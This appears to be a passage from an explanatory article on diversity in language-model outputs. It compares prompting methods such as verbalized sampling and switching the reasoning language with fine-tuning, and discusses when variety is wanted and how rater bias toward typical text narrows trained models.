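These results don't prove that support size caused the changes in utility, because an extra 1,800 training steps alter many things besides the number of likely first tokens, such as how reliably a model ends its answers. But they do show that 189 steps was a poor stopping point for GPT-OSS-20B.

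### Other ways to add variety

Methods that don't change the model's weights avoid the risk of weakening its arithmetic. One such method is to ask for several answers at once. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests prompts such as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". A model that tells the same coffee joke in every new conversation will usually write five different jokes when asked for five in one reply.

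For poems, stories and jokes, the paper compares this prompt with direct requests and with a plain request for a list. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over several models from 2025.

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
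| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list with probabilities made diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct requests, but much of the increase came from asking for a list. For jokes, a plain list produced nearly nine tenths of the increase. Human raters also found little difference between the two kinds of list. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they gave pairs of jokes 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities.

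*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less benefit from asking for probabilities. On questions with many simple answers, GPT-4o covered 94.1% of them when asked to list all it could, up to 1,000, and 92.2% when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 96.5% and 97.8%, respectively. Asking for probabilities evidently adds little when a model already has to list everything it can.

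In *Verbalized Sampling*, more variety did not always lower quality, at least as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect depended on the model and the prompt. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality by 4.3 points on two smaller models and 2.7 points on two larger ones. A version that spread the requests over several turns of a conversation raised quality by 0.7 points on the smaller models and 5.0 points on the larger ones.

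Lists suit a person who wants ideas, but they don't prevent repeated answers across separate requests. A thousand users who each ask for one city will still receive mostly the same few cities, unless software requests a list without showing it to the user and draws from it. A model's unique-output rate across separate conversations also doesn't measure how varied its lists are.

Changing the language a model reasons in, as in the Hebrew example from Xu and Zhang, does work for separate requests. They tested four models and 15 languages. The table compares English with the average of the other 14 languages on NoveltyBench's Curated prompts.

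| Model | Classes as a share of answers, English | Other languages | Quality, English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% | 95.8 | 93.6 |

Quality fell by an average of one to about two points out of 100, but the loss varied by language. With the DeepSeek model, reasoning in Hebrew raised the share of classes to 49.6% and lowered quality to 89.2. Danish did better on both, at 51.9% and 93.0. French lost no quality but raised the share only to 42.3%. Anyone using this method should therefore test individual languages rather than rely on the average. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored nearly everything above 90, so a stricter judge might find differences that these scores don't show.

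The gains from switching away from English are smaller than those from fine-tuning. With 15 answers per prompt, switching raised Qwen3-8B from about 4.3 classes to 5.4. Soft-target fine-tuning raised it from 4.2 to 6.9 with ten answers per prompt on the Curated prompts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different temperatures and sorted answers into classes differently. But none of Xu and Zhang's average results shows a collapse like GPT-OSS-20B's, and a user can switch back to English at any time.

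### When is variety wanted?

NoveltyBench assumes that every prompt calls for different answers. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that the value of variation depends on what a task is for, and distinguishes four aims. When the aim is factual accuracy, variation usually means error. When the aim is to be useful or interesting to a user, as in brainstorming, variation is usually welcome. Fair representation also calls for variation, because a model that always describes people from the majority leaves everyone else out. Safety calls for consistency, because a model is unsafe if it complies with a dangerous request even one time in ten.

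One request can involve several of these aims. Dhingra's example is "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" The facts about drug interactions and the refusal to recommend a dangerous dose should be the same in every answer. The range of treatments should be wide and include therapy as well as medicines.

But a model can cover a wide range of treatments without varying its answers. It could describe both medicines and therapy to every patient, which Dhingra calls intra-response pluralism, rather than medicines to one patient and therapy to the next, which Dhingra calls inter-response diversity. Describing both is clearly better for a patient. Top-90% support size and the unique-output rate measure only differences between answers, so a model that always gives the same full and balanced reply would score as badly as one that always recommends the same medicine.

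When a prompt asks for one fact out of many, broader support is useful only if the added answers are correct. Baldelli and colleagues asked for a capital city in Africa, and the answers they print from the original Qwen3-14B include only Abuja and Cairo. The soft-target version added Lomé, which is correct, but also gave Lagos as the capital of Nigeria, which it has not been since 1991. Its utility score was 4.24, against 4.23 for the original, so the score reflected neither the new capital nor the mistake. The hard-target version scored 6.78, with correct answers such as Addis Ababa and Nairobi.

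Variety can also be valuable at one level and harmful at another. Two programs for the same task may differ in every line but must return the same result. A recommendation service should suggest different films to different people, but each person's suggestions should fit their taste. Businesses often want even less variation, and Dhingra notes that a commercial chatbot that answers the same question in different ways fails to meet its owner's requirements.

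This is a problem for any training that changes a model's behaviour on every kind of request. Baldelli and colleagues trained on requests for random numbers, but the effect spread to car recommendations, where nobody had asked for randomness. A better method would broaden answers only when the request calls for it. *PRISM* (2026) similarly criticises existing methods for rarely letting users adjust diversity. Dhingra's framework helps identify the conflict but, by its own account, does not determine which aim should take priority.

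### Breadth that a score does not reward

Extra breadth can be useful even when the utility score is low. The score adds up the quality of the different answers, but many users need only one excellent answer. For example, ten different story ideas, one rated 10 and nine rated 2, have an expected utility of 2.8, while ten different ideas all rated 4 have a utility of 4.0. A novelist who will write only one book would prefer the first set.

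The advantage of broader support grows when a computer can check the answers. If one model always solves the same 50 of 100 math problems, and another has a 10% chance of solving any of the 100 on each attempt, then with one attempt per problem the first solves 50 and the second about 10. With 50 attempts per problem and a reliable proof checker, the first still solves 50 and the second solves more than 99. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes this case for mathematical proofs, where repeated sampling helps only if the attempts follow different lines of reasoning.

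Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, depends on breadth in the same way. If all the attempts are versions of one solution, the model cannot learn about any other from the rewards, and *PRISM* describes how improvement then stalls. A strong but rare solution has to appear at least once before training can make it more common.

Synthetic data provides direct evidence that variety can be worth more than individual ratings suggest. *Verbalized Sampling* used several kinds of prompts to have GPT-4.1 write sets of 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then fine-tuned small models on each set, with solutions from another model. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 27.2% of the questions in three mathematics tests before this training and 26.1% after training on questions from direct requests. Training on questions from plain lists raised the figure to 30.5%,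 and training on questions from a multi-turn prompt that also asked for probabilities raised it to 34.8%. The prompts may have changed the questions' difficulty as well as their variety, but rating each question on its own would probably not have distinguished the harmful set from the helpful ones.

The ratings may also favour familiar answers. People tend to like text that is easy to process, and *Verbalized Sampling* looks for this preference in a public collection of human ratings. The paper models a rating as

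r(y) = u(y) + α ln b(y),

where u(y) is the true usefulness of answer y, b(y) is its probability under a pretrained model, and α measures the preference for typical text. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. Raters therefore scored the more predictable answer as more helpful on average. Predictable answers may really have been clearer or better organised, so not all of this is necessarily bias.

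Such a preference would also narrow the models that learn from the ratings. The usual training method rewards high ratings but penalises departures from the pretrained model with a strength β. When several answers are equally useful, the optimal model gives each a probability proportional to b(y)^γ, where b(y) is its pretrained probability, γ = 1 + α/β, and α is the strength of the raters' preference. If three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20% and γ is 2, they end at 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%. A reward model trained on the same ratings would also favour this narrower distribution, so a benchmark that relies on it could penalise a model for returning to the original probabilities.

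Some drawbacks of narrow answers are also invisible to any single user. Dhingra cites work by Anderson and colleagues in which different people's ideas were more similar to one another when they used a language model to come up with them. Each person might have been satisfied with the help, and a score based on one user's ten answers would not show that thousands of others had received the same ten.

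These arguments justify keeping breadth only where someone can pick out the good answers or needs a large and varied set. They do not help a person who asks GPT-OSS-20B for one car model and gets one that no one makes. Keeping the broader model but sampling at a lower temperature when someone needs a single reliable answer might serve both kinds of user. This would work only if the model still gives good answers higher probability than bad ones after training. Baldelli and colleagues sampled the fine-tuned models only at temperature 1, so nobody yet knows how much of GPT-OSS-20B's lost utility a lower temperature would restore.
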